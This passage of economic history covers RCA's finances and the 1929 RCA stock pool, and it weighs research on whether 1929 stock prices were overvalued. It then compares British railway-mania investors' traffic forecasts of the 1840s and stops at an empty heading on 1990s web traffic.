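Overcapacity would have hurt RCA less if the company had controlled the market. According to Scott and Walker, it had less than a quarter of the market for receivers between 1922 and 1927, although many people had expected its patents to give it a monopoly. Manufacturers bought many of their parts from specialist firms and assembled the sets with a lot of hand labor, so big factories had little cost advantage over small ones. Dozens of significant companies competed, and most brought out new models every year. As late as 1940, the largest company had only 14.4% of sales.

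RCA had to give its dealers large discounts to keep their attention. In 1922 these were 25% to 33.3% off the list price. By February 1928 dealers got 40% and wholesalers 52.5%, so RCA received $47.50 for a set with a list price of $100.

RCA also protected its dealers and distributors against price cuts. When it reduced the list price of a set, it refunded them the difference on every one they had not yet sold. A $20 cut with 50,000 sets unsold would therefore cost RCA $1 million in refunds alone. This was a sensible way to persuade dealers to keep sets in stock in a rising market, but it left RCA with much of the loss when prices fell.

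In RCA's *Annual Report for the Year 1930* (1931), the directors recalled that capital had been readily available "to every new enterprise in this field" during the boom. They blamed the fall in profit on the depression, price reductions and the "widespread liquidation of radio sets" by other manufacturers. High share prices had probably helped finance some of the factories whose output was now driving down the price of radios.

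The collapse was worst for the specialist set makers. Cater mentions recent receiverships, including that of a company called Earl. Shareholders who bought Kolster Radio at its 1929 peak had lost about 99% of their money by 1930. They had bet on the right product, since millions more households bought radios after 1930. Many of those households chose cheap table sets known as midgets, introduced by firms outside the established industry.

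#### RCA's count of radio homes

RCA did not give shareholders a count of homes with radios in its reports for 1927, 1928 or 1929. In March 1931, after its profit had almost vanished, the directors told shareholders that an estimated 14 million to 15 million homes had a set, compared with 13.5 million that had a telephone and 20 million with electricity. Telephones had taken 53 years to reach that many homes and electricity 49, while radio had taken ten.

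The comparison was fair, and radio had spread much faster. There were 11 million to 12 million sets at the start of 1930, and the count grew by roughly 3 million that year. Meanwhile, RCA's gross income fell by a quarter, and its earnings for common shareholders fell from $10.4 million to $320,000. RCA's directors saw the count as both an achievement and a warning, calling it an indication of "the need for diversification".

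RCA's gross income was back to $102.6 million in 1931, almost exactly its 1928 level. Its profit was $0.8 million, compared with $19.8 million in 1928, according to RCA's *Annual Report for the Year 1931* (1932). RCA also wrote down its buildings, equipment, inventories and investments by $31.5 million. In 1932, gross income fell to $67.4 million and the company lost $1.1 million, according to its *Annual Report for the Year 1932* (1933).

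The number of RCA shareholders also rose, from 25,000 in April 1929 to 103,851 at the end of 1931. The directors took this as a sign of confidence in the company, but it could equally mean that large holders had sold to small ones, or that far more people could afford a share at $10 than at $100.

### The 1929 pool in RCA stock

A pool was a group of traders who agreed, often in writing, to let one manager trade a particular stock for them for a set time and to share the profit or loss. In the usual account, the manager bought and sold heavily so that the stock kept appearing on the ticker tape, the printed record of trades that brokers' offices followed. The public noticed and bought, and the pool sold to them at a higher price. According to Cater, pools did best in stocks with "an air of mystery", which radio had.

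The most famous trader of RCA stock was Michael J. Meehan. In an earlier burst of trading, described in Time's *Stock Trading Fury*, he bought and sold the stock for Arthur Cutten of Chicago and the Fisher brothers of Detroit. Many other traders, betting that the price would fall, had sold shares they did not own. When they later had to buy those shares, Cutten and the Fishers held so many that the price jumped by $30, or $6 per new share.

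The pool that the U.S. Senate investigated operated in 1929. *Fat Profits for Wall Street Operators* (Manawatu Times, 1932), a Washington dispatch printed in New Zealand, summarized documents that investigators presented to a Senate committee in May 1932. The pool had made about $5 million in roughly a week. Its participants included the financier John Raskob, the car maker Walter Chrysler, Charles Schwab and Percy Rockefeller. It also gave $92,000 to people who had not taken part, including $19,000 to the actor Eddie Dowling. Meehan, whose firm had helped manage the pool, left for Europe the night before the hearing.

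Meehan was also the stock exchange's specialist in RCA, the broker on the trading floor who kept the book of other people's waiting orders. Time's *Bear Hunt (Cont'd)* quotes the committee's lawyer describing Meehan as a member of the radio pool. A trader named Smith corrected him: "The pool account has always been in his wife's name." A pool that knew what was in the specialist's book would have had a great advantage over the public, but Smith would not agree that specialists passed on such information.

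Time later wrote that Meehan had pulled RCA's price up to $549, or $109.80 per new share. The pool may have raised the price somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. RCA had already risen from about $17 to $84 during 1928, and the shares peaked at $114.75 several months after the pool's week of trading ended.

#### What later research found about pools

Jiang, Mahoney and Mei (2004), in *Market Manipulation*, tested the usual claim that pools pushed share prices artificially high. They studied 55 stocks for which Senate records contained a dated pool agreement. They collected daily prices and trading volumes from newspapers and compared each stock with others in its industry. If the claim were true, the pool stocks should have risen faster than the others and then fallen further.

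The pool stocks beat their industries by only about 4% on average, and individual stocks ranged from 24% below their industry to 42% above it. The gain lasted through the weeks when the pools were probably selling. Jiang and colleagues then followed the stocks through the crash and the Depression, from September 1929 to the end of 1939. Stocks whose companies had been selling new shares at the time of the pool did worse than their industries, while the rest did about as well as theirs.

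Jiang and colleagues conclude that pool members were mostly trading on better information, not fooling the public. At least 12 of the 55 pools included an officer or director of the company whose stock they traded. RCA's pool had many insiders, and RCA was negotiating a merger that became public soon after the pool began. The merger was probably the plan to combine RCA's message business with the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation's, which they announced on March 30, 1929. They abandoned the plan two years later because Congress had not changed the law to allow the merger.

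The study is good evidence against the idea that pools caused the boom in the stocks they traded, but weaker evidence that RCA's price was reasonable or that no investors were harmed. A stock can perform as well as its industry for ten years and still have been far too expensive at the start, if the whole industry was. Investors who sold RCA shares to insiders just before the merger news also missed a gain that went to the insiders.

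The statistics for RCA alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Its price moves on days of heavy trading tended to continue the next day, as they would if well-informed people were buying or, for a while, if manipulators were successfully pretending to be well informed.

### The case that buyers made a reasonable bet

RCA's earnings per share more than doubled every year from 1925 to 1928, rising from 27 cents to 57 cents, $1.23 and then $3.20. If they had doubled again in 1929, the peak share price would have been only 18 times that year's earnings.

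RCA shares had been a good buy at a high price-earnings ratio before. At $8.60 in January 1926, a share cost about 32 times its 1925 earnings, or 22 times excluding a one-time write-off. That is not so different from 36. An investor who refused to pay that much would have missed the whole rise in the share price.

The second part of the case was RCA's patents, whose royalties let it profit from a radio boom even when customers preferred other brands. In 1927, after courts had upheld some of its fundamental patents, RCA licensed 25 manufacturers that had been infringing them. Royalties rose from almost nothing in 1926 to $6.4 million in 1928 and cost little to collect. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its monopoly complaint against the company in December 1928. By the end of 1929 RCA had licensed 36 set makers, but it still did not license the superheterodyne, a circuit that was better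 at separating one station from another.

RCA also had several new businesses. It was putting sound equipment into movie theaters and had 565 under contract in the United States by the end of 1929. It owned part of a film company and a large part of NBC, and in October 1929 it agreed to make car and home radios with General Motors. People buying RCA shares did not have to believe that all of these businesses would succeed.

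RCA's growth record is less encouraging because most of the rise in earnings from 1925 to 1928 came from a higher profit margin. Gross income only doubled, while the amount of each dollar left for common shareholders rose sixfold, from 3 cents to 18 cents. The margin could not rise sixfold again, because that would take it above a dollar. After 1928 earnings could grow quickly only if sales did, and that depended on selling to households without a radio or persuading others to replace theirs. The share of American homes without a radio fell from 84% in January 1926 to just over half in 1929.

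The royalties were valuable but too small to justify the share price. Valued at 30 times their 1928 amount, ignoring tax, they would have been worth about $29 a share. They also depended on the sales of RCA's licensees, so a price war that hurt those companies would reduce RCA's royalties too. Licensing also strengthened RCA's competitors. According to Radio Broadcast, RCA's David Sarnoff told a Senate committee that the company had earned less on its sets than its licensees had on theirs, even after they had paid royalties.

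A buyer who had studied the accounts in early 1928 could therefore have made a good argument for the shares. Justifying $114.75 is much harder, at least without assuming that RCA would grow far beyond selling radios. The Depression made the result worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, but the price depended on profits rising sevenfold, and even an ordinary recession could have prevented that.

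Those who had bet on broadcasting were right about where RCA's profits would come from. NBC was profitable by 1930, and by 1938 it contributed most of RCA's earnings, according to Radio Annual. RCA's estimated profit for 1937 was $9 million, less than half its 1928 profit. In December 1937 it paid the first dividend on its common stock, 20 cents a share.

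## Earnings and the "new era" case for 1920s stock prices

Few of the companies whose shares boomed in the 1920s could cite a count that grew as fast as the number of homes with radios. General Motors, one of the two most heavily traded stocks along with RCA, had large profits and paid dividends. People who defended the general level of stock prices therefore talked mostly about earnings. Their "new era" argument was that earnings had begun to grow so dependably that they justified far higher share prices than before.

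Most of the market looked much cheaper than RCA relative to earnings. McGrattan and Prescott (2003), in *The 1929 Stock Market*, divided market values from the end of August 1929, when prices were near their peak, by 1929 earnings.

| Company or group | Market value | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | $2,086 million | 12.1 |
| General Motors | $3,132 million | 13.2 |
| General Electric | $2,852 million | 36.9 |
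| RCA | $648 million | 56.4 |
| 20 railroads | $8,361 million | 13.6 |
| 50 industrial companies | $26,086 million | 18.4 |
| 20 utilities | $8,702 million | 33.1 |

RCA's ratio is lower here than the 73 given earlier, which used the September peak price and a slightly lower earnings figure. A modest growth forecast could justify buying General Motors at 13 times earnings, but buying utilities at 33 times earnings required a much higher growth forecast.

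### Smith's comparison of stocks and bonds

The best-known evidence for holding shares came from Edgar Lawrence Smith's short 1924 book, *Common Stocks As Long Term Investments*. Smith set out to prove that stocks were the better investment when consumer prices were rising and bonds were better when prices were falling, because bond interest is fixed in dollars.

Smith used data for the 56 years ending in 1922 to make about a dozen comparisons, using varied methods, of how a stockholder and a bondholder would have fared over different periods. Novel Investor's *Common Stocks As Long Term Investments by Edgar Lawrence Smith* recounts that his theory failed, but that in testing it he found a long-run advantage for stocks that he had not been looking for.

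Smith attributed the advantage to reinvested profits. Companies paid out only part of their profits as dividends and put the rest back into the business, which raised later earnings. Smith found that share prices had risen by an average of 2% to 3% a year and credited most of the rise to this reinvestment. In those decades, stocks also normally paid more in dividends than good bonds paid in interest, because people considered stocks riskier. A stockholder therefore started with a higher income than a bondholder and also got some growth.

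The higher starting income depended on the share price. Suppose a share pays a $6 dividend, and both the dividend and the share price grow by 2.5% a year. A good bond pays 5%. The investor reinvests all income in the same investment.

| Investment | Starting yield | Yearly return | $1,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share bought at $100 | 6% | 8.5% | $5,110 |
| Share bought at $200 | 3% | 5.5% | $2,920 |
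| Share bought at $300 | 2% | 4.5% | $2,410 |
| Bond | 5% | 5% | $2,650 |

Smith's evidence that stocks had beaten bonds came from buyers closer to the first row, who bought when stocks were cheap. As investors moved into stocks later in the 1920s, prices rose until dividend yields fell below bond yields. According to Novel Investor, buyers carried on because prices were still going up. Smith's evidence had become a reason to buy stocks even when they were expensive.

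The book's influence on investors is hard to measure, but people who lived through the boom thought it mattered. The Yale economist Irving Fisher, writing within months of the crash, linked its publication to the rise of investment trusts, the funds through which many small investors bought shares. The investor Benjamin Graham (1974), in *The Future of Common Stocks*, called the book a "watershed" and described its findings as the justification for the bull market. But Graham was looking back 50 years, and the claim that buyers stopped caring about price comes mainly from critics like him.

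Before the crash, some authors argued in print that high prices would last. Novel Investor's *New Levels in the Stock Market by Charles Amos Dice* quotes Dice's 1929 book, which argued that stocks had left their old, lower level behind. Dice addressed investors with "a long point of view", by which he meant the next two or three years. Smith's evidence gave investors little reassurance over so short a period.

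### Fisher's reasons for high prices

Fisher is famous for saying in October 1929 that stock prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Time (2014) calls this one of the most mistaken market readings ever. On October 22, The New York Times reported his view that prices were low, and the crash began two days later. Fisher believed what he was saying, and he lost the roughly $10 million he had made in the boom.

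In *The Stock Market Crash—And After*, Fisher (1930) set out the "new era" case for 1920s stock prices. The book has chapters on reinvested earnings, mergers, scientific research, industrial management, cooperation from labor, seven years of stable money, and the benefits of Prohibition.

Most of these were reasons to expect higher earnings. On management, Fisher described better planning of factories and of the division of work, which he called "Fordizing". On research, he reported that AT&T employed 4,000 scientists and that 59% of 599 manufacturers in one survey were doing research. He also cited the Commissioner of Patents, who said the government had granted more patents in ten years than in the century after 1789. Like railroad mileage, though, the number of patents doesn't show how much of the gain will go to shareholders.

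Stable money and labor peace also made business steadier, which could lower the return that investors required. Small changes in required return and expected growth can greatly change what a stock is worth. In the earlier example, a company growing 5% a year was worth 15 times earnings to investors who wanted a 9% return. If they want 8% and expect 6% growth, it is worth 30 times earnings. Someone who believed that the economy had become slightly safer and faster-growing could reasonably pay twice as much.

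In *The Stock Market Crash—And After*, Fisher wrote that mergers had pushed utility shares to about 26 times earnings before the crash, compared with about 14 for the whole market in the first nine months of 1929. He admitted that some mergers raised costs. He also argued that a merger raises the share price at once, while its savings may take 12 to 18 months to appear in dividends, so a high price-earnings ratio might only look excessive. He may have been right, but an investor in 1929 had no way to tell whether a high ratio reflected future savings or a mistake.

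The economic facts behind Fisher's optimism were sound. Harold Bierman of Cornell University notes that output per worker, manufacturing output and the use of electricity were all rising quickly, while wholesale prices fell by only 0.9% a year from 1923 to 1929. By Bierman's figures, the average price-earnings ratio of 45 industrial stocks was not extreme. It rose from about 12 to 14 during 1928 and passed 15 in 1929.

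But profits grew more slowly than share prices. McGrattan and Prescott estimate that American corporations earned $7.9 billion after tax in 1925, $7.0 billion in 1927 and $9.2 billion in 1929. Profits were about the same share of the economy in 1929 as in 1925. They rose 31% from 1927 to 1929, while the Standard & Poor's (S&P) index of 90 large stocks rose 64% between January 1928 and September 1929. Better factories could explain part of the rise in prices, but the rest depended on investors paying more for each dollar of earnings.

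### Graham and Dodd on the trend of earnings

Benjamin Graham and David Dodd attacked this change in their textbook *Security Analysis* (1934). Before the war, they wrote, a careful investor asked whether a company had steady dividends, stable earnings over several years, and enough assets behind its shares. New era investors held that a share's value depended entirely on what the company would earn in the future. They gave little weight to dividends and assets, and used past earnings only to judge which way earnings were heading.

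Graham and Dodd accepted that value depends on the future, but they objected that nobody could check the new standard. Past earnings are facts, but extending their trend into the future is a guess. Competition and diminishing returns tend to slow companies that are growing very fast, and a rising trend looks most convincing near the top of a business boom.

A hypothetical company shows how much a stock's value depends on the guess. Its earnings grew 20% a year over the last five years, from $2.41 a share to $2.89, $3.47, $4.17 and $5.00. It pays out 60% of its earnings, and investors require a 9% return. Every row of the table starts from this record.

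| What the buyer expects | Value per share | Multiple of last year's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings stay at $5.00 | $33 | 7 |
| Earnings drop to their five-year average, then grow 5% a year | $54 | 11 |
| Earnings grow 5% a year | $79 | 16 |
| Earnings grow 20% a year for 5 more years, then 5% | $148 | 30 |
| Earnings grow 20% a year for 10 more years, then 5% | $259 | 52 |

In the third row, a price of $259 is more than three times what the share is worth, even though the company never has a bad year.

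Reinvestment alone is unlikely to produce the growth in the last two rows. A company that keeps 40% of its earnings must make 50% a year on each reinvested dollar to grow by 20% a year, compared with 12.5% to grow by 5%. Any other source of growth, such as a rising profit margin, runs out eventually, as RCA's did after 1928.

The older, cautious rule of ten times average earnings had a drawback too. It would value this company at $36, and an investor who followed it would have passed up many good companies, including RCA in 1926. But Graham thought having no standard did more damage. In *Common Sense Investing*, a collection of his papers, Graham (1974) blames "New Era madness" for erasing the distinction between investing in common stocks and speculating in them.

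### Were prices too high in 1929?

By the summer of 1932 the S&P index was 77% below its September 1929 level. This drop doesn't prove that prices had been too high in 1929, because almost nobody had foreseen the Depression. So economists have looked for evidence from 1929, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

#### Funds that cost more than their holdings

Investment trusts provide the most direct test. Many were closed-end funds, which sold a fixed number of shares and used the money to buy securities. Investors who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else, so a fund's share price could differ from the value of the securities it held.

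In *The Bubble of 1929*, De Long and Shleifer (1990) gathered fund prices and the values of the funds' holdings from the financial press. The median established fund sold for 37% more than its holdings in the first quarter of 1929 and 47% more in the third. By December it sold for 8% less than its holdings. If a fund's holdings were priced at the market average of 19 times earnings, a buyer who paid a 47% premium was paying 28 times earnings.

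Investors also bought funds that owned other funds. The investment bank Goldman Sachs started the Goldman Sachs Trading Company in December 1928. One of its largest holdings was Shenandoah, another Goldman fund, which held shares in a third, Blue Ridge. If each fund sold for 50% more than its holdings were worth, a buyer of Goldman Sachs Trading Company shares would pay $3.38 for each dollar of stock held through Blue Ridge.

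De Long and Shleifer used the premiums to estimate how overpriced ordinary shares were:

1. They estimated fair value from past growth in dividends, with a method that deliberately allows for large swings.
2. They compared the gap between actual prices and fair value with the median fund premium. A premium one percentage point higher went with a gap about half a point wider.
3. After World War II the average fund sold for about 15% less than its holdings, which they took as normal. In July 1929 it sold for about 45% more, or 60 points above normal.
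4. Half of 60 gives an overpricing of about 30%.

Less generous assumptions about fair value raised the estimate to 45% or 80%.

The obvious defense of the premiums is that buyers were paying for the managers' skill, but this is difficult to apply to a fund whose manager had mainly picked another fund run by the same bank. *The Magazine of Wall Street* defended premiums on the basis of skill in September 1929, suggesting that a fund earning 20% a year might deserve a price 150% to 200% above the value of its assets. *The Stock Market Crash of 1929* (McGrattan and Prescott 2001), an earlier version of their study, also raises the possibility that buyers were paying for skill.

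The evidence that buyers overpaid for funds is strong, but the evidence that they also overpaid for ordinary stocks such as General Motors is weaker. De Long and Shleifer have only a few observations for each quarter of 1929, and they base their normal discount on data from decades later. They also concede that ordinary stocks could have been fairly priced while funds were not, because traders could bet against stocks more easily. They still think stocks were overpriced, because the funds swung from premiums to discounts as the whole market fell.

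#### What lenders charged

*Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market*, by Peter Rappoport and Eugene White, uses the unusually high interest rate on loans for buying stock to estimate how large a fall in share prices lenders feared.

A lender who advances $75 against $100 of stock loses money only if the price drops by more than a quarter before anyone can sell the stock, and the borrower doesn't make up the difference. During the boom, brokers raised the share of the price that customers had to pay themselves from about 25% to 40% or 50%. A 50% down payment should have made the loans safer and the interest rate lower, but by late 1929 the rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than its normal relationship with other rates would predict.

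Rappoport and White calculated that, to worry lenders that much, the bubble would have to account for 177 to 188 points of a Dow Jones index that stood at 343, or more than half. They assumed the bubble grew steadily until it burst, and they pieced together the size of the cushions from scattered reports.

McGrattan and Prescott instead attribute the high rate on brokers' loans to the Federal Reserve's effort to stop banks from financing speculation. In February 1929 it told banks not to borrow from it for that purpose, and rates on the loans jumped soon afterward. *In Search of Stock Market Bubbles*, a critique published in *The Journal of Economic History*, argues that the case for a bubble rests solely on how Rappoport and White interpret the gap in interest rates.

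The objection has merit. Loans to brokers grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion in October 1929, and heavy demand can raise an interest rate even when lenders aren't afraid. But neither heavy demand nor the Federal Reserve's policy fully explains why lenders also wanted bigger cushions. Hardly any lenders lost money, and only 0.16% of stock exchange members failed in 1929, a smaller share than in an average year. Either the lenders' fear was exaggerated or the bigger cushions protected them.

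#### The value of corporate capital

McGrattan and Prescott concluded that Fisher was right. They compared the value of everything American corporations owned with the price of their shares, measuring both relative to gross national product (GNP), the economy's total output for the year.

The shares' market value was at most 1.67 times GNP. Buildings, equipment, inventories and land had cost about 1.4 times GNP, or 1.26 times after allowing for taxes on dividends. By that measure, shares were up to 33% too expensive.

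Companies also owned things that statisticians did not count, such as patents, research and efficient organization. McGrattan and Prescott inferred the value of this intangible capital from profits:

1. They estimated that capital normally earned 4.73% a year after inflation.
2. At that rate, physical capital worth 1.42 times GNP should have earned about 6.7% of GNP.
3. Profits actually averaged 8.3% of GNP, so the other 1.6% must have come from intangible capital.
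4. The economy was growing by 2.6% a year, and they assumed intangible capital grew with it. A growing stream of profit is worth far more than a fixed one, so the 1.6% implies intangible capital of about 0.87 times GNP.

Adding it, after taxes, brought the total to 1.9 times GNP. Shares at 1.67 were slightly cheap.

The method doesn't require guessing what investors expected, but the result is very sensitive to the return used in the first step. The second row below is McGrattan and Prescott's main estimate, and the other rows apply their formula to different returns.

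| Normal return on capital | Value of corporations, as a multiple of GNP | Share prices compared with value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 2.7 | 39% lower |
| 4.73% | 1.9 | 13% lower |
| 5.0% | 1.7 | 2% lower |
| 5.5% | 1.4 | 19% higher |
| 5.9% | 1.26 | 33% higher |

At a 5.9% return, physical capital accounts for all the profits, leaving nothing for patents or organization. McGrattan and Prescott consider this rate much too high because good corporate bonds paid 4.7%. But investors usually want a higher return from shares than from bonds, and American shares have earned more than 5.9% a year after inflation over the long run.

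The 2001 version assumed growth of 3.64% a year, and its verdict changed only at a return of 6%. The formula also assumes that the profits of the late 1920s would keep growing with the economy. If some of those profits came from a business-cycle upswing, the estimate of intangible capital is too high. In McGrattan and Prescott's favor, 1.67 is the highest of their five estimates of what shares were selling for. The two lowest are both 1.24, about the value of the physical capital alone.

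#### Patents and mood

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008), Tom Nicholas studied how the stock market valued companies' patents from 1910 to 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important cause of the boom. The crash did not significantly lower the value of patents relative to physical capital.

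This supports Fisher's claim that research mattered and counts against the idea that the crash exposed worthless inventions. It doesn't show that stock prices were right, because investors could have overvalued patents and factories by the same proportion.

Other researchers have looked for signs of crowd behavior. In *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s*, White and Rappoport found that the prices of popular stocks moved together more than the companies' shared prospects could explain. This pattern existed before the boom, grew stronger during it, and was strongest in the early 1930s. They say it is consistent with a fad, but the timing suggests that fear can produce it as well as enthusiasm.

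Kabiri, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Sentiment in the Economy*, built a monthly index of mood from *Wall Street Journal* articles between 1920 and 1934. They separated changes in mood from changes in economic conditions and found that mood moved share prices by up to about 10%, much less than De Long and Shleifer's 30%.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree mostly because each uses a different benchmark for what is normal. De Long and Shleifer use the later discount on funds, Rappoport and White the usual gap between interest rates, and McGrattan and Prescott a return close to that on bonds. If shares were 30% too expensive, corporations were worth about 1.28 times GNP, which leaves almost nothing for intangible capital. That is hard to believe of an economy that included AT&T's laboratories and General Motors, but so is the idea that investors should have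 accepted a bond's return on something as risky as shares. Moderate overpricing of the whole market, with much greater overpricing of funds, would fit most of the evidence, but no study has established a figure. The historian Maury Klein (2001) reviewed seven decades of research in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929* and found little agreement about the crash's causes or consequences.

Even knowing for certain whether the market as a whole was overpriced would be little help in judging RCA. Its shares made up 2.5% of the value of the 50 industrial companies in McGrattan and Prescott's table. If they had been worth only a third of their price, the group's value would have been less than 2% lower, well within the error of any of these estimates. A market that was 30% too expensive on average could also have contained bargains.

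McGrattan and Prescott's value for all corporations works out to 21.6 times earnings. At that ratio, RCA would have been worth about $248 million, or 38% of its market price. Some companies deserve a higher ratio than average, and RCA had valuable patents. But a buyer at 56 times earnings needed reasons to think RCA would grow much faster than other companies, and Fisher's evidence about American industry did not provide them.

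## What studies of other technology booms found

British railway investors in the 1840s had a forecast of yearly revenue for each new line, which buyers of RCA shares and Northern Pacific bonds never got. Specialists made these forecasts by a standard method, and opponents could challenge them before a committee of Parliament. Many investors lost heavily anyway. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko compares the forecasts with what the railways later earned.

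### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways, but a company needed Parliament's approval before it could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. At the end of 1845 the country had about 2,500 miles in operation. Construction spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's budget was about £50 million.

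The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. They had first sold for £50, once reached £120, and for some years paid a 10% dividend. At the end of 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted that the company would pay the next dividend.

#### How traffic takers made a forecast

Promoters hired people called traffic takers to estimate how much business a line would get. The method dated from 1832 and went roughly like this:

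1. Post observers along the existing road, day and night for about two weeks, and count the stagecoaches.
2. Allow ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one.
3. Double the number of passengers, because a railway would attract new travelers.
4. Charge each of them about two old pence a mile (a pound was 240 pence).
5. Add the freight already moving by road in the same direction, at railway rates and without doubling it.
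6. Assume that traffic then stays at this level for good.

On a hypothetical 100-mile road, 40 four-horse coaches carry 400 passengers a day. If a railway doubled that to 800, each paying two pence a mile for the full distance, its revenue would be about £243,000 a year. Promoters in the mid-1840s usually told Parliament that a line would cost about £20,000 a mile, which comes to £2 million for this one. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the profit would be £146,000 a year, or 7.3% of the line's cost. Forecast returns for the lines that Parliament approved in 1845 averaged about 7%.

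Railway forecasts from the 1830s held up surprisingly well. The historian M. C. Reed compared six railways' 1836 projections with their 1843 results. The figures are in thousands of pounds.

| Six railways combined | Forecast, 1836 | Result, 1843 | Result as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 5,687 | 11,597 | 204% |
| Passenger revenue | 613 | 554 | 90% |
| Freight revenue | 433 | 287 | 66% |
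| Running costs | 461 | 320 | 70% |
| Profit | 585 | 520 | 89% |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | – |

Odlyzko estimates that two more years of growth brought revenue to within 5% or 10% of the forecasts by 1845. The forecasters were lucky that their mistakes canceled out. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid 1.31 pence a mile instead of two and traveled an average of 23 miles instead of 29. Together, these figures imply about 79% of the forecast passenger revenue. By 1844–45, after more growth, the company's total revenue was 7% below forecast.

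Passenger counts therefore gave a very different picture from financial figures. Samuel Smiles, a railway secretary, published a table showing that 13 railways carried 230% of their forecast passengers and 250% of their forecast freight tonnage in 1846. Both supporters and critics of the boom repeated that traffic had exceeded "the most sanguine expectations", and many investors treated a forecast return of 7% as a minimum.

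Readers of the railway newspapers could have checked whether revenue had far exceeded forecasts. Construction had cost about twice as much as planned, and dividends averaged about 5%, while promoters in the 1830s had mostly promised 10% to 15%. If revenue had only matched the forecasts, the doubled cost would have halved the promised dividends to between 5% and 7.5%, so revenue could not have been far above the forecasts.

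#### The revenue that investors needed

By the mid-1840s, investors expected a good railway to pay a 10% dividend. Odlyzko estimates that they should have expected the industry's capital to reach at least £200 million by about 1850, counting only the lines Parliament had already approved, and £400 million if the enthusiasts' plans went ahead. If running costs took a third of revenue, a 10% return required annual revenue equal to 15% of capital, or £30 million to £60 million. The industry's revenue in 1845 was about £6 million.

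Odlyzko then asks how much the traffic takers' own method could have justified for the whole country:

1. Coaches paid tax according to their capacity, so the tax office knew how many seats there were. In 1834, coaches in England and Wales could have carried passengers a total of 597 million miles. About three-fifths of the seats were full, which makes 358 million.
2. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year.
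3. Scotland would add about £1 million. But the planned railways covered only about half the length of the main coach roads, so £6 million is still a generous figure.
4. In 1845, railways earned £56 from freight for every £100 from passengers, which suggests another £3 million or so.

The total is about £9 million, but the forecasts for all the approved lines added up to at least £24 million, probably because several competing lines counted the same coach passengers. A committee that examined one line at a time could find its forecast reasonable, even though the forecasts together required far more coach passengers than there were.

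In 1851 the railways took in £14.4 million. That was well above the predicted £9 million, because the method ignored economic growth, and freight brought in more than twice what it would have predicted. But revenue was less than half the minimum needed to pay investors 10%. If running costs took 40% of revenue, about £8.6 million was left, a 3.5% return on roughly £246 million of capital.

The investors were right that Britain would use railways, but they overestimated the new lines, which earned less per mile than the old ones. In 1845 the average mile earned about £2,400 a year. The 4,000 miles that opened over the next five years earned at most £1,500 each, and Odlyzko thinks £1,250 more likely. A committee of York and North Midland shareholders calculated that, after interest, the company's lines authorized by Parliament before 1845 earned 7.65%, those from 1845 earned 4.15%, and those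 from 1846 earned 0.07%. A branch to Harrogate, which the committee also examined, cost four times the original estimate. It brought in £10,557 a year instead of the £20,000 its promoters had forecast, partly because two other lines now ran to the same town.

Investors also misjudged where people would want to go. They expected most passengers to travel the full length of a line, so they backed "direct" railways that took the shortest route between distant cities and missed the towns in between. The science writer Dionysius Lardner showed in 1846 that the average trip was only 15 miles. Jay Cooke's pamphlet for the Northern Pacific appealed to the same belief in end-to-end travel 25 years later, citing 500 miles saved on the way to San Francisco.

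#### Why the warnings had little effect

The boom had powerful critics, including *The Times*, *The Economist* and James Morrison, a member of Parliament. But they mostly argued that the country could not afford to build so fast and could spare at most £20 million or £30 million a year. Hardly anyone asked whether the finished lines would be profitable. An investor who accepted the critics' argument could reasonably expect a few difficult years followed by dividends, and Odlyzko suspects that the warnings encouraged people to invest.

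People also remembered the boom of the mid-1830s, when British investors rushed into railway shares and prices then collapsed. A few years later, the railways turned out to be decent investments. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that boom both wildly speculative and profitable, and compares its real spending, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the modern United States. Someone scared into selling in 1837 would have learned not to listen to pessimists. J. R. McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the 1840s, had predicted since 1832 that railway shareholders would do badly, and he was wrong until the late 1840s.

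The traffic takers dropped out of the hearings, and Parliament approved the 1847 lines without their testimony. Odlyzko suspects that promoters were glad to be rid of witnesses who promised only 7%, though he admits that his evidence is weak.

Investors did react when a warning was about dividends. In August 1846, George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally did not think the current dividend could last. Some of them left at once for the street where brokers traded railway shares. The company's share price fell from about £235 to £223 in two days.

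#### Were these investors foolish?

Odlyzko calls the investors' state of mind a "collective hallucination". But economists who have tested railway share prices statistically find that they can explain prices throughout the mania by dividends, growth and risk, without assuming a bubble.

Brontë's shares show how both views can be partly right. A 10% dividend on a £50 share was £5, so someone who paid £120 at the peak earned 4.2% a year. That return was modest, but the price was not unreasonable if the railway could keep paying £5. A statistical test that compares prices with dividends will show little unusual in this case. Odlyzko argues that the dividend could not last once thousands of miles of new line opened, which the test doesn't measure.

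But Odlyzko expects a lot of investors. He says the method behind the £9 million estimate worked by luck, and an investor who expected steady growth had good grounds for rejecting it. Actual revenue was 60% higher than the estimate. The better argument against the investors is that even with this growth, the railways took in less than half of what they needed.

Some writers think the railway network justified the losses. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put that idea to Odlyzko and to William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote *Boom and Bust*, and found them less positive. In 1855, *The Economist* called the railways an honor to the country but, "commercially", "great failures".

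### Counting web visitors and internet traffic in the 1990s

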